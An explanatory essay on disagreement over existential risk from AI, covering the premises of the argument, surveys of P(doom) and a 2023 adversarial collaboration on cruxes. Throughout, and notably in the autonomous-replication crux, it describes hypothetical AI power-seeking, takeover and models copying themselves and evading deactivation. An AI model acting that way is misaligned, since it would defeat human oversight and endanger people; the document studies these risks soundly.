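# Why some people accept arguments about AI risk and others do not, and how the difference can be studied

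## What the two sides disagree about, and what an intuition is

The AI risk argument is that advanced artificial intelligence may cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss, such as the end of people's control over their own future. Parts of it are sixty years old. Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that I. J. Good argued in 1965 that the first machine more intelligent than people would be the last invention people need to make, and that Vernor Vinge predicted in 1983 that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic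 and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

People who know the argument well still disagree about it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Yet Hinton puts the chance of doom between 10% and 20%, while LeCun thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Such an estimate is informally called P(doom), a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. "Concerned" people assign a high probability to such a catastrophe, and "skeptical" people assign a low one. Neither label implies a mistake, and many skeptics still think the risk is too high. Since Hinton and LeCun both know the technical facts, their disagreement probably has another explanation,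 and one candidate is that they start from different intuitions.

### The argument in five premises

The argument comes in many versions, most of which need something like these five premises:

1. People will build AI far more capable than themselves.
2. This AI will pursue goals of its own.
3. Some of those goals will conflict with human survival or human control.
4. In such a conflict, the AI could prevail.
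5. Society will not prevent this in time.

If all five hold, AI may cause an existential catastrophe. (The conclusion has a "may" in it because premise 4 has a "could".)

The best-known step-by-step version of the argument has six premises. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that by 2070 it will be feasible to build powerful AI systems that act as agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. Its third premise is that aligned systems, which have the objectives their designers intend, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. The last three are that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans, that the problem will grow until humanity has lost all power, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability and arrived at about 5% overall. The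 list of five covers similar ground, but it separates the AI's ability to win (premise 4) from society's failure to stop it (premise 5), while Carlsmith combines them in the premise about disempowerment. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a separate claim that some systems will know they are AI systems, and whether they are still in training.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, so multiplying the estimates gives the probability that all five are true. Someone who gives each premise 90% ends up at about 59%. At 60% each, the result is only about 8%, even though that person thinks every premise is more likely true than false. Both figures leave out other routes to catastrophe, such as people using AI as a weapon.

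Skeptics object to different premises. Klainerman, a mathematician, rejects premise 1. He expects machines to outperform people at more and more tasks, but he sees no evidence that they can invent new concepts or keep improving themselves without human direction. Another mathematician, Timothy Gowers, objected to premise 2. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he recalls that his main objection in January 2025 was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill everyone. The philosopher David Thorstad concentrates on the step from having goals to seizing power, which bears mostly on premise 3. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he grants that power would help an AI reach many goals, but replies that money would help him reach many of his, and he still would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Financial Express reports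 that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, regards AI failures as an engineering problem that companies can manage, which amounts to denying premise 5.

### What an intuition is

Philosophers disagree about what kind of mental state an intuition is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intuition* (2012) describes three types of answer. David Lewis thought intuitions were simply opinions. Peter van Inwagen suggested that some of them are tendencies that make a belief attractive without leading a person to accept it. George Bealer held that an intuition is a distinct kind of conscious episode in which a statement seems true. Timothy Williamson has looked for such episodes in himself and reports finding only an inclination to believe.

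Paradoxes are a problem for Lewis's answer because they suggest that an intuition can remain after a person gives up the belief that went with it. In a paradox, several statements each seem true, but they cannot all be true. Someone who works out which one is false and stops believing it often finds that it still seems true. The encyclopedia compares this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them.

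The encyclopedia's entry covers only intuitions reached by reflection alone, such as that no square could have five sides. It leaves out experts' hunches, such as an experienced nurse's sense that an infant has sepsis. This is too narrow for disputes about AI, which are almost always about what will happen in the world rather than what must be true. An intuition is better defined here as a judgment that seems right to someone who has not derived it from stated reasons, and that affects which reasons that person finds convincing.

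People on both sides express intuitions. One respondent to the February 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* wrote, "I just don't see how humans retain control of something way more capable". Klainerman writes that human creativity draws on faculties "whose workings do not appear to be reducible to algorithms and calculations". Both writers also give reasons, but these two sentences report how things seem to them. A reader who shares the respondent's intuition will find premise 4 nearly self-evident, while one who shares Klainerman's will want a great deal of evidence before accepting premise 1.

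Intuitions are easy to confuse with forecasts. A forecast gives the probability of an outcome, usually by some date, and may rest on a statistical model, past cases or only an intuition. Scribner reports that Hinton, who had offered a probability of AI doom himself, told CNN in August 2026 that people who give such numbers are giving their "gut feeling". In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticize P(doom) figures for presenting vague intuitions as measurements. Even if they are right, the number and the intuition are separate, since two people who find the danger equally real may give probabilities of 5% and 30%.

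People who agree on every probability can still disagree about values, which are judgments about what would be good or bad. Thorstad lists philosophers whose views would allow someone to deny that the end of humanity is a catastrophe, for instance because wiser and more numerous successors might replace humans.

A bias is a tendency to err in one direction, so anyone who calls an intuition a bias needs to show that it errs that way. Someone could in principle test this for the nurse by comparing the nurse's hunches with the diagnoses. There are no past encounters with superhuman AI to check intuitions about AI risk against, so it is usually hard for either side to prove that the other side is biased.

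A conclusion reached by argument should weaken when a premise supporting it fails, whereas an intuition may stay as strong as it was. Gowers describes the debate as a stack of layers, with the objections that come to mind at once at the bottom, the standard rejoinders above them, and the answers to those rejoinders above that. Someone who drops an objection after hearing a good rejoinder, and changes their view a little, was relying on that objection. If they drop one objection after another without changing their view, it probably rests on an intuition that the objections were attempts to put into words. The same test applies to someone concerned about AI risk who replaces one doom scenario with the next.

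We can test the definition on someone who finds no fault with any premise but still rejects the conclusion. She may simply have multiplied probabilities. If she gives each of five premises a 60% chance, she ends up at about 8% for the conclusion, and no special intuition is needed to explain her answer. Or she may feel close to certain of each premise and still find the conclusion incredible. She then faces a paradox in the encyclopedia's sense, because she is logically committed to thinking that at least one premise is false but cannot say which.

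Philosophers treat this second state of mind as reasonable. In a well-known thought experiment, a surgeon could kill one healthy visitor and use the organs to save five patients. Some versions of utilitarianism imply that the surgeon should do it, and philosophers count the sense that this would be wrong as evidence against the theory, even before anyone has found the faulty step. It is less clear that such intuitions count as evidence against predictions. The surgeon's case is fully described and requires a moral judgment, while the future of AI is a question of fact, and factual claims that once seemed absurd have often turned out to be true.

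The other awkward case is the person who accepts the conclusion before hearing the argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a talk at Harvard University began, the audience's median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was already in the 40–60% band. The median among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%. The audience had chosen to attend, and many had no doubt met the argument before, so the study does not show what people think before any exposure to it. Still, the definition can be applied sensibly to such an audience. A listener who trusts Hinton's word has a stated reason, namely testimony. A listener who has read a book on the subject may hold a reasoned conclusion. But a listener to whom it simply seems obvious that a more intelligent kind of thing displaces a less intelligent one has an intuition, and the talk will only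 add premises to support it.

### Three things that "accepting the argument" can mean

A person who claims to accept the AI risk argument may mean that it is valid and its premises are plausible, that catastrophe has a high probability, or that somebody ought to act. People often treat these claims as the same, but a person can hold any one of them without the other two.

Accepting only that the argument is plausible is the easiest position to imagine. A philosopher could teach the argument as valid and well made, put the risk at one in ten thousand, and oppose any slowdown because it would delay new medicines. A small survey of 103 AI researchers in October 2026 suggests that it is common to find the risk plausible without supporting action. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving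 system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. So at least a fifth found the danger plausible but did not ask for a slowdown.

People can also give a high estimate of the risk from AI without being persuaded by the five premises or calling for a halt. One of the AI safety leaders in the February survey expected full extinction to be hard to bring about, and thought most of the danger lay in consequences of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse. Someone could give a high estimate on those grounds alone, and a fatalist could add that nothing will help. Many members of the public seem to see danger without calling for a halt. In a September 2026 poll of American adults, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity and 48%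 wanted a pause in development, so at least 15% saw such a risk without favouring a pause. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) discusses an earlier YouGov survey, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity and 85% of chatbot users called the chatbots helpful. This survey is weaker evidence, because people who use chatbots may still want strict laws.

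A person can want action without finding the argument plausible or thinking catastrophe likely. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, the political strategist Steve Bannon has called for slower AI development, and his wing of the American right worries about jobs, children's safety, the power of technology companies and traditional values. None of these worries depends on premise 1. *AI as Normal Technology* dismisses the probability estimates but supports a broad "big tent" safety movement. It is perhaps more common to find the argument plausible, think catastrophe unlikely and want action anyway. *AI might kill everyone* takes this position and puts P(doom) at "only a few percent".

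Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, states the reasoning behind that last position as a rule of safety: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Gowers calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save more than eight million lives in expectation. He joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute on roughly this basis, though he says he is far too uncertain to defend any particular estimate.

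### The range of positions in late 2026

Individual estimates of the risk range from almost 0% to almost 100%. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at above 95% and LeCun at below 0.01%. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, as putting the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number in September but saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Huang says there is no chance that AI will end the world by 2030.

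Surveys of groups give less extreme figures. The largest recent one is by the research organisation AI Impacts, which questioned AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The analysis included 1,580 respondents, and the response rate was about 10%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) notes that a separate panel of experts gave much lower figures for a differently worded question. That question seems to have been about the death of at least a tenth of the world's population, judging by Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg column.

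| Group | Outcome | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from AI, no date | Median 10% | Portfolio |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25% | *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |

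The estimates in the table are for very different outcomes, so they can't be read as three answers to the same question. Wording alone can also shift such answers. Even one person's estimate can be reported in different ways. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of "a catastrophic outcome" at 10–25%, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction.

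Estimates of the risk are spread over a wide range rather than split into two groups. In the AI Impacts survey, a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, according to Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. The median estimate, 10%, is much higher than LeCun's and much lower than Yudkowsky's. The safety leaders' estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, even though their summit's organisers had invited them because they already worked on such risks.

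People with low estimates have even less in common. LeCun draws a comparison with nuclear war, Klainerman relies on a theory of the human mind, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to the whole practice of estimating. Others, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, want attention on harms AI already causes, such as biased facial recognition. Texas Public Radio divides the American debate into at least half a dozen factions, and people's probability estimates are a poor guide to who works with whom. In September 2026 Bannon appeared at the same Washington conference as the socialist senator Bernie Sanders to demand restrictions on AI, while Elon Musk, whose P(doom) is around 20%, continued to build it.

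## Cruxes, and what two months of structured debate found

One way to find out why two people disagree about AI risk is to ask each of them what would change their mind. A crux is a question whose answer would do that. If someone puts the risk at 20% because nobody knows how to give an AI the goals its designers intend, then "Will researchers solve that problem by 2030?" is a crux for them. It isn't a crux for someone who puts the risk near zero because killing every human would be extraordinarily difficult, since a solution wouldn't change their estimate.

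Some people also use "crux" for any event that would alarm them, however improbable. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), call such an event a red flag. If AI killed ten thousand people in one disaster and a hundred thousand in a later one, nearly everyone would be alarmed, but a skeptic who gives this a one-in-500 chance can't expect to learn much by waiting for it. The researchers count a question as a strong crux only if learning the answer would change someone's estimate a lot on average, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

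Two people can also look for cruxes together. In the 2010s, the Center for Applied Rationality, an American nonprofit, developed a practice called double crux for its reasoning workshops. Two people start with a claim they disagree about and look for a narrower one they also disagree about, where changing either person's mind would also change their mind about the original claim. Suppose Ana expects AI to wipe out humanity, Ben doesn't, and both find that their view depends on whether AI systems would resist being switched off. They can then argue about shutdown, which is easier to test than extinction. If they can't settle that either, they look for a further crux. The method doesn't require probabilities or a referee, but it only works if the two people share a crux, and they may not.

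### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, encountered the disagreement about AI in 2022, when it held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, 89 experts on particular risks and 80 superforecasters took part between June and October. Superforecasters are generalists with outstanding records in past forecasting tournaments. Participants made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

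The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 12% chance that it would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the difference was largest for AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 short-run questions.

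Some readers thought the participants had not engaged properly. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many had never met the arguments for AI risk before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who had taken part, noticed no experts who knew much about machine learning. If they were right, a longer debate between better-prepared people should have produced more agreement.

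### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study designed jointly by people who disagree and who agree in advance what evidence would change their views. The full report came out in March 2024. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, the peer-reviewed paper by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, appeared in the December 2025 issue of *Risk Analysis*. Its subtitle refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, while the 2024 report's subtitle had "potential and pitfalls".

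The organisers recruited 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants. The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended or approved the concerned participants.

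Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics began by reading *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most later attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Everyone debated in an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. On each call, the two participants summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls.

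Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 precise questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. They also developed four questions meant to take about an hour each. Nearly all the questions were about events that might happen by the end of 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high the risk from AI would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what the risk would have to be if the event did not happen.

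The risk was an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this strictly, as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI that took control of the world but left billions of people alive and productive would not count, although it would count under the AI risk argument stated earlier.

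| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| 11 concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians moved slightly closer, but little of the change was due to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said that since the recent release of GPT-4, governments and the public had taken the risk more seriously than they had expected. Another had learned that other human species fared less badly after *Homo sapiens* appeared than they had thought. One now gave more weight to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The largest rise was from 0.4% to 1.1%.

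Similar stubbornness appears outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars from other adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% said, in effect, "it's complicated". The 22 participants in 2023 had less reason to change their minds, because they had mostly exchanged arguments, while many of those scholars had run new studies together.

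Rosenberg and colleagues consider four explanations for the lack of agreement. The groups may have misunderstood each other, expected different things to happen by 2030, expected different things to happen later, or disagreed about matters beyond AI.

### Whether the groups understood each other

At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants listed much the same arguments for skepticism as the skeptics did: extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The skeptics were about as accurate about the concerned side's arguments, listing the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of alignment and the commercial incentives to be careless. They also listed an argument that the concerned participants seldom made, that people should be cautious about an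 extremely dangerous possibility even if it is unlikely. The concerned participants may have made it less often because most of them did not think the danger was very unlikely.

These lists make serious misunderstanding unlikely. But the researchers judged the match themselves, and someone can summarise an argument correctly without seeing why it persuades other people. Some participants complained afterwards that the other group had misunderstood them or got facts wrong. The preparation was also uneven, since only the skeptics had a reading list and sessions with specialists. The study is therefore better evidence on whether skeptics need to hear the case for concern than on whether the concerned need to hear the case against it. The report calls the evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems right.

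### Two measures of a crux

To find out whether the groups disagreed because they expected different things by 2030, the researchers needed a way to rank the questions. They used two measures, which both start from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare probabilities. If *a* is the right probability for an event and someone forecasts *b* instead, then

KL(*a*, *b*) = *a* log(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))

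is the average amount they lose on a logarithmic scoring rule. (The report's figures use logarithms to base 10.) The researchers preferred this to subtracting one percentage from the other because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a move from 15% to 18%.

**Value of information** is how much learning the answer to a question is expected to change one person's belief. Let *r* be the person's current estimate of the risk, *r*₁ their estimate if event C happens, and *r*₀ their estimate if it doesn't. Then

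value of information = P(C) × KL(*r*₁, *r*) + P(not C) × KL(*r*₀, *r*).

The report gives the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. The formula puts the value of this crux at about 0.0045. A question that revealed whether the catastrophe will happen would have the maximum value for Alice, about 0.217, so her crux is worth about 2% of the maximum. That is on a par with the questions that the concerned group found most informative.

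**Value of discrimination** is how much learning the answer is expected to narrow or widen the gap between two people. Their disagreement, D, is the KL divergence taken in both directions and added up: what the first person would gain by adopting the second's estimate if the second is right, plus what the second would gain by adopting the first's if the first is right. Then

value of discrimination = D now − [*w* × D if C happens + (1 − *w*) × D if it doesn't].

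Because the two people usually disagree about how likely C is, the weight *w* is the geometric mean of their odds, converted back into a probability. The report calls the question a convergent crux if the result is positive, which means the two can expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and a divergent crux if it is negative.

### The crux that narrowed the gap most

The best convergent crux was about autonomous replication. The question was whether ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, can acquire resources, and can avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. This question, together with a quick version of it, was the most convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The runner-up was the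 most convergent for only seven pairs.

The report works through the numbers for a typical pair it calls Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, gives the finding a 15% chance, and Yael, who is concerned, gives it 31.5%. Their compromise is 22.17%.

| | Blake's estimate of the risk | Yael's estimate | Gap in percentage points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If testers report these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
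| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |
| Average, weighted at 22.17% | | | 21.7 | 0.466 |

According to the report, Blake and Yael will disagree by 21.48 points on average once they know the answer, which is 5.35% less than now. Weighting the gaps in the table gives 21.7 points instead, about one point below the original 22.7. The two figures differ because the researchers measured the reduction in D, a KL measure, and then took the same percentage off 22.7 points to get roughly 21.48. D falls from 0.493 to 0.466, which is consistent with 5.35% after allowing for rounding. It shrinks by a slightly larger percentage than the average gap because it also depends on the ratio between the two people's odds.

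Blake's and Yael's estimates move closer together only if testers do not report these abilities. If testers do report them, Yael's estimate rises by nearly eight points while Blake's barely moves, so the gap widens. The medians for the two groups lead to the same conclusion. The median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold after such a finding, from 0.1% to 1%, but that is less than one percentage point, and the median skeptic gives the finding only a 1% chance. The groups are more likely to converge because 2030 passes without the finding and the concerned participants' median falls slightly, from 25% to 22.78%.

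Even this modest convergence depends on the compromise over *w*. The average gap after the answer is still 22.7 points by Yael's own probabilities, because Yael's current estimate already accounts for both possible answers, and nobody can consistently expect evidence to push their estimate in one direction. The gap would shrink to about 20.9 points by Blake's probabilities, because Blake thinks the reassuring answer is more likely than Yael does. The predicted 5% therefore holds if the event's true probability lies somewhere between Blake's and Yael's estimates. If the skeptics are right that such a finding is very improbable, the concerned participants will probably move further than they expect.

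One skeptic worked out the rule about expected evidence during a call. They guessed that there was a 50% chance they would change their estimate in the next seven years, almost certainly upward. They then realised that the estimate must already be too low and raised it tenfold, to 0.00001%.

### Why one side's cruxes left the other unmoved

Expectations about the years to 2030 explain little of the disagreement. Each participant's own best question had a median value of 5.29% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.53% among the skeptics. These figures are somewhat inflated, because picking the best of 37 rough answers favours answers that are too high by chance. Six questions had zero value for the median participant in each group. They included whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require testing before companies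 deploy AI systems.

The questions that did matter were different for each side, as these medians show.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Skeptics: chance of the event | Skeptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
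| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

Each side was uncertain about a different step in the argument. The concerned participants already believed that a superhuman AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone, and were unsure whether anyone would learn to give it the right ones. Many skeptics doubted that anything could kill everyone by 2100, or that an AI would seek power at all. Double crux fails in this situation because further study of one side's uncertainty gives the other side no reason to change its mind.

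Distrust between the groups adds to the problem. For each group, the most informative question resolving before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this was probably not deference. If people whose reasoning you trust have become much less worried by 2030, you can infer that they have seen something that would persuade you too. You can't infer this about people whose reasoning you think is flawed, and one skeptic made this point about the alignment researchers. The concerned group would learn a little if superforecasters changed their minds, while the median skeptic would learn nothing if alignment researchers did.

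The answer to the question about alignment researchers would therefore probably move the groups further apart. Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, would drop to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic at 0.0000001%, would not change her estimate in either case. Both think the researchers probably won't halve their estimates, and using the compromise probability of about 5%, D grows by 10%.

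A low estimate of the risk also limits how far a skeptic can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. Expecting only small changes is therefore not evidence of a closed mind.

Near-term events may matter more than the 5% figure suggests. The researchers never asked how people would respond to several events at once, and a run of surprises might have a larger effect than any single one. Better questions may also exist. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for them by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters rather than holding a debate. The interviews produced 75 questions, which the researchers also scored by value of information.

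### What the groups expected after 2030

Over a longer period, both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. So these skeptics, unlike Klainerman, largely accept the first premise of the AI risk argument, or something close to it.

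The survey also asked how likely AI was to cause at least one of these outcomes within 1,000 years: human extinction (intentional or not), a fall of more than half in the human population, or a miserable life for the typical person (below 4 on a ten-point scale of well-being). The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance, and the median skeptic gave 30%.

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
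|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

(Medians for separate periods need not add up, so the skeptics' first three figures come to nearly 40% and not 30%.)

The concerned group expects most of the danger to come soon, while the skeptics spread it over centuries. The groups also gave very different dates for when AI will have displaced humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median date was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics, three of whom (out of 11) answered "never". The skeptics expect very capable AI this century, but in follow-up calls and written comments they gave reasons why displacement could take some 350 years longer. They argued that many important tasks would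 still require people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide against using powerful AI widely or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that people will have built powerful AI by 2100 without deploying it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

The answers to the 1,000-year question are weak evidence that the two sides agree about the risk and differ only about its date, because the question includes outcomes much milder than extinction and most of the evidence on forecasting skill covers periods of two years or less. The groups also remained far apart on the core of the AI risk argument. The concerned group's median probability that an AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the skeptics' was about 0.02%. When the threshold was the death of 60% of humanity within five years instead of extinction,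 the medians were 32% and 1%, so the disagreement was not only about whether a few people would survive.

The concerned participants also thought a very good outcome was more likely. They gave a 38% chance that by 2100 powerful AI will be in use and typical well-being will be above 8 out of 10, while the skeptics gave 13.5%. The skeptics thought a middling result was more likely. The groups may disagree mainly about how much AI will change the world, for better or worse.

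### Disagreements that go beyond AI

The last explanation is that the two groups reason differently about the future in general. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that events rarely follow a theory. The concerned participants tended to start from the extinctions that followed when humans arrived on most continents, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

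Teshi, one of the concerned participants, described the contrast as "default-success" against "default-failure". A skeptic multiplies the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and gets a low risk, while a concerned person multiplies the probabilities of the things that must go right for humanity to survive and gets a low chance of survival. Both calculations can be free of errors, but they start from opposite assumptions about what happens by default, and the calculations can't show which assumption is correct.

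This explanation is the most interesting of the four and has the weakest evidence. The researchers measured the groups' expectations about AI, but they inferred the groups' general habits of reasoning from forum posts, calls and comments, and illustrated them with quotations. A proper test would give the same people a controversy unrelated to AI and see whether they split along the same lines. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest such work and leave open whether professional training, social incentives or motivated reasoning account for part of the difference.

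### How much weight the study can bear

With 11 people on each side, one or two different recruits could have changed many of the results. The researchers checked this by repeatedly drawing new samples of 11 from the existing participants. Among the concerned, a few top questions, including the one about alignment researchers, kept their high rank. Most of the skeptics' ranking was little better than chance, although the question about superforecasters' opinions outranked any given other question in about three-quarters of the samples.

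The organisers also chose people because they disagreed. This is sensible for studying disagreement, but it makes the debate over AI risk look more divided into two camps than it is. In the AI Impacts survey, half of the AI researchers gave estimates between 1% and 25%, compared with eight of these 22 people at the start of the study. The two groups also differed in background. One consisted mostly of superforecasters and the other of people whom a foundation active in AI safety had recommended or approved, so the study can't separate the effect of people's intuitions from that of their profession and friends.

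The wording of the questions is another weak point. "Successfully evade being deactivated" could mean that a model rents servers from several companies and restarts itself when one copy goes down, or that it breaks into a guarded computing centre, which is much harder. Wesley, a concerned participant, said the forecast depended heavily on which behaviour would count. If a skeptic imagines a harmless technicality and a concerned person imagines a machine fighting off a government, they will seem to disagree about what the event would mean, but they are thinking of different events. Some concerned participants even thought a positive result would be reassuring, because it would show that the tests work.

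People also probably don't know how they would react. When the concerned participants spent ten minutes on the pair of escalating AI disasters, their median estimate of the risk if these happened was 37%. In the version that allowed an hour, the median was 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, but several then lowered them that same spring because politicians had begun to pay attention. Both measures of a crux depend on such answers, so the 5% is a rough indication.

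### The 2030 questions in December 2026

One question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize problem, an open problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or the Collatz conjecture. In practice, this has already happened, because the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists, was proved with AI in November 2026. Formally, a panel would still have to confirm that prompts to an AI system produced the key pieces of the solution. The median skeptic had thought this outcome more likely (20%) than the median concerned participant had (10%).

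If the participants predicted their own reactions correctly, the proof should barely change the disagreement. The median skeptic put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't. The median for the concerned participants was 20% if AI solved one and 23.75% if it didn't, so among them the advance would, if anything, go with slightly less worry. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether they reacted as they predicted.

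Most of the other questions will stay open for another three or four years unless the events they concern happen first. One of these is the question about autonomous replication, for which the answer that would bring Blake's and Yael's views closer together can't be known before the end of 2030.

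## Extrapolating from present AI systems

Nobody has observed an AI far more capable than people, so most opinions about one start from the systems that exist today. People reason about future systems in three common ways. Some extend a measured trend, expecting models that have improved at a steady rate for years to keep improving at that rate. Some treat present failures as lasting limits, and conclude from a model's mistakes in simple sums that machines of its kind can't reason. Others set present systems aside and reason from an imagined extreme case, such as an AI that pursues one goal with unlimited ability.

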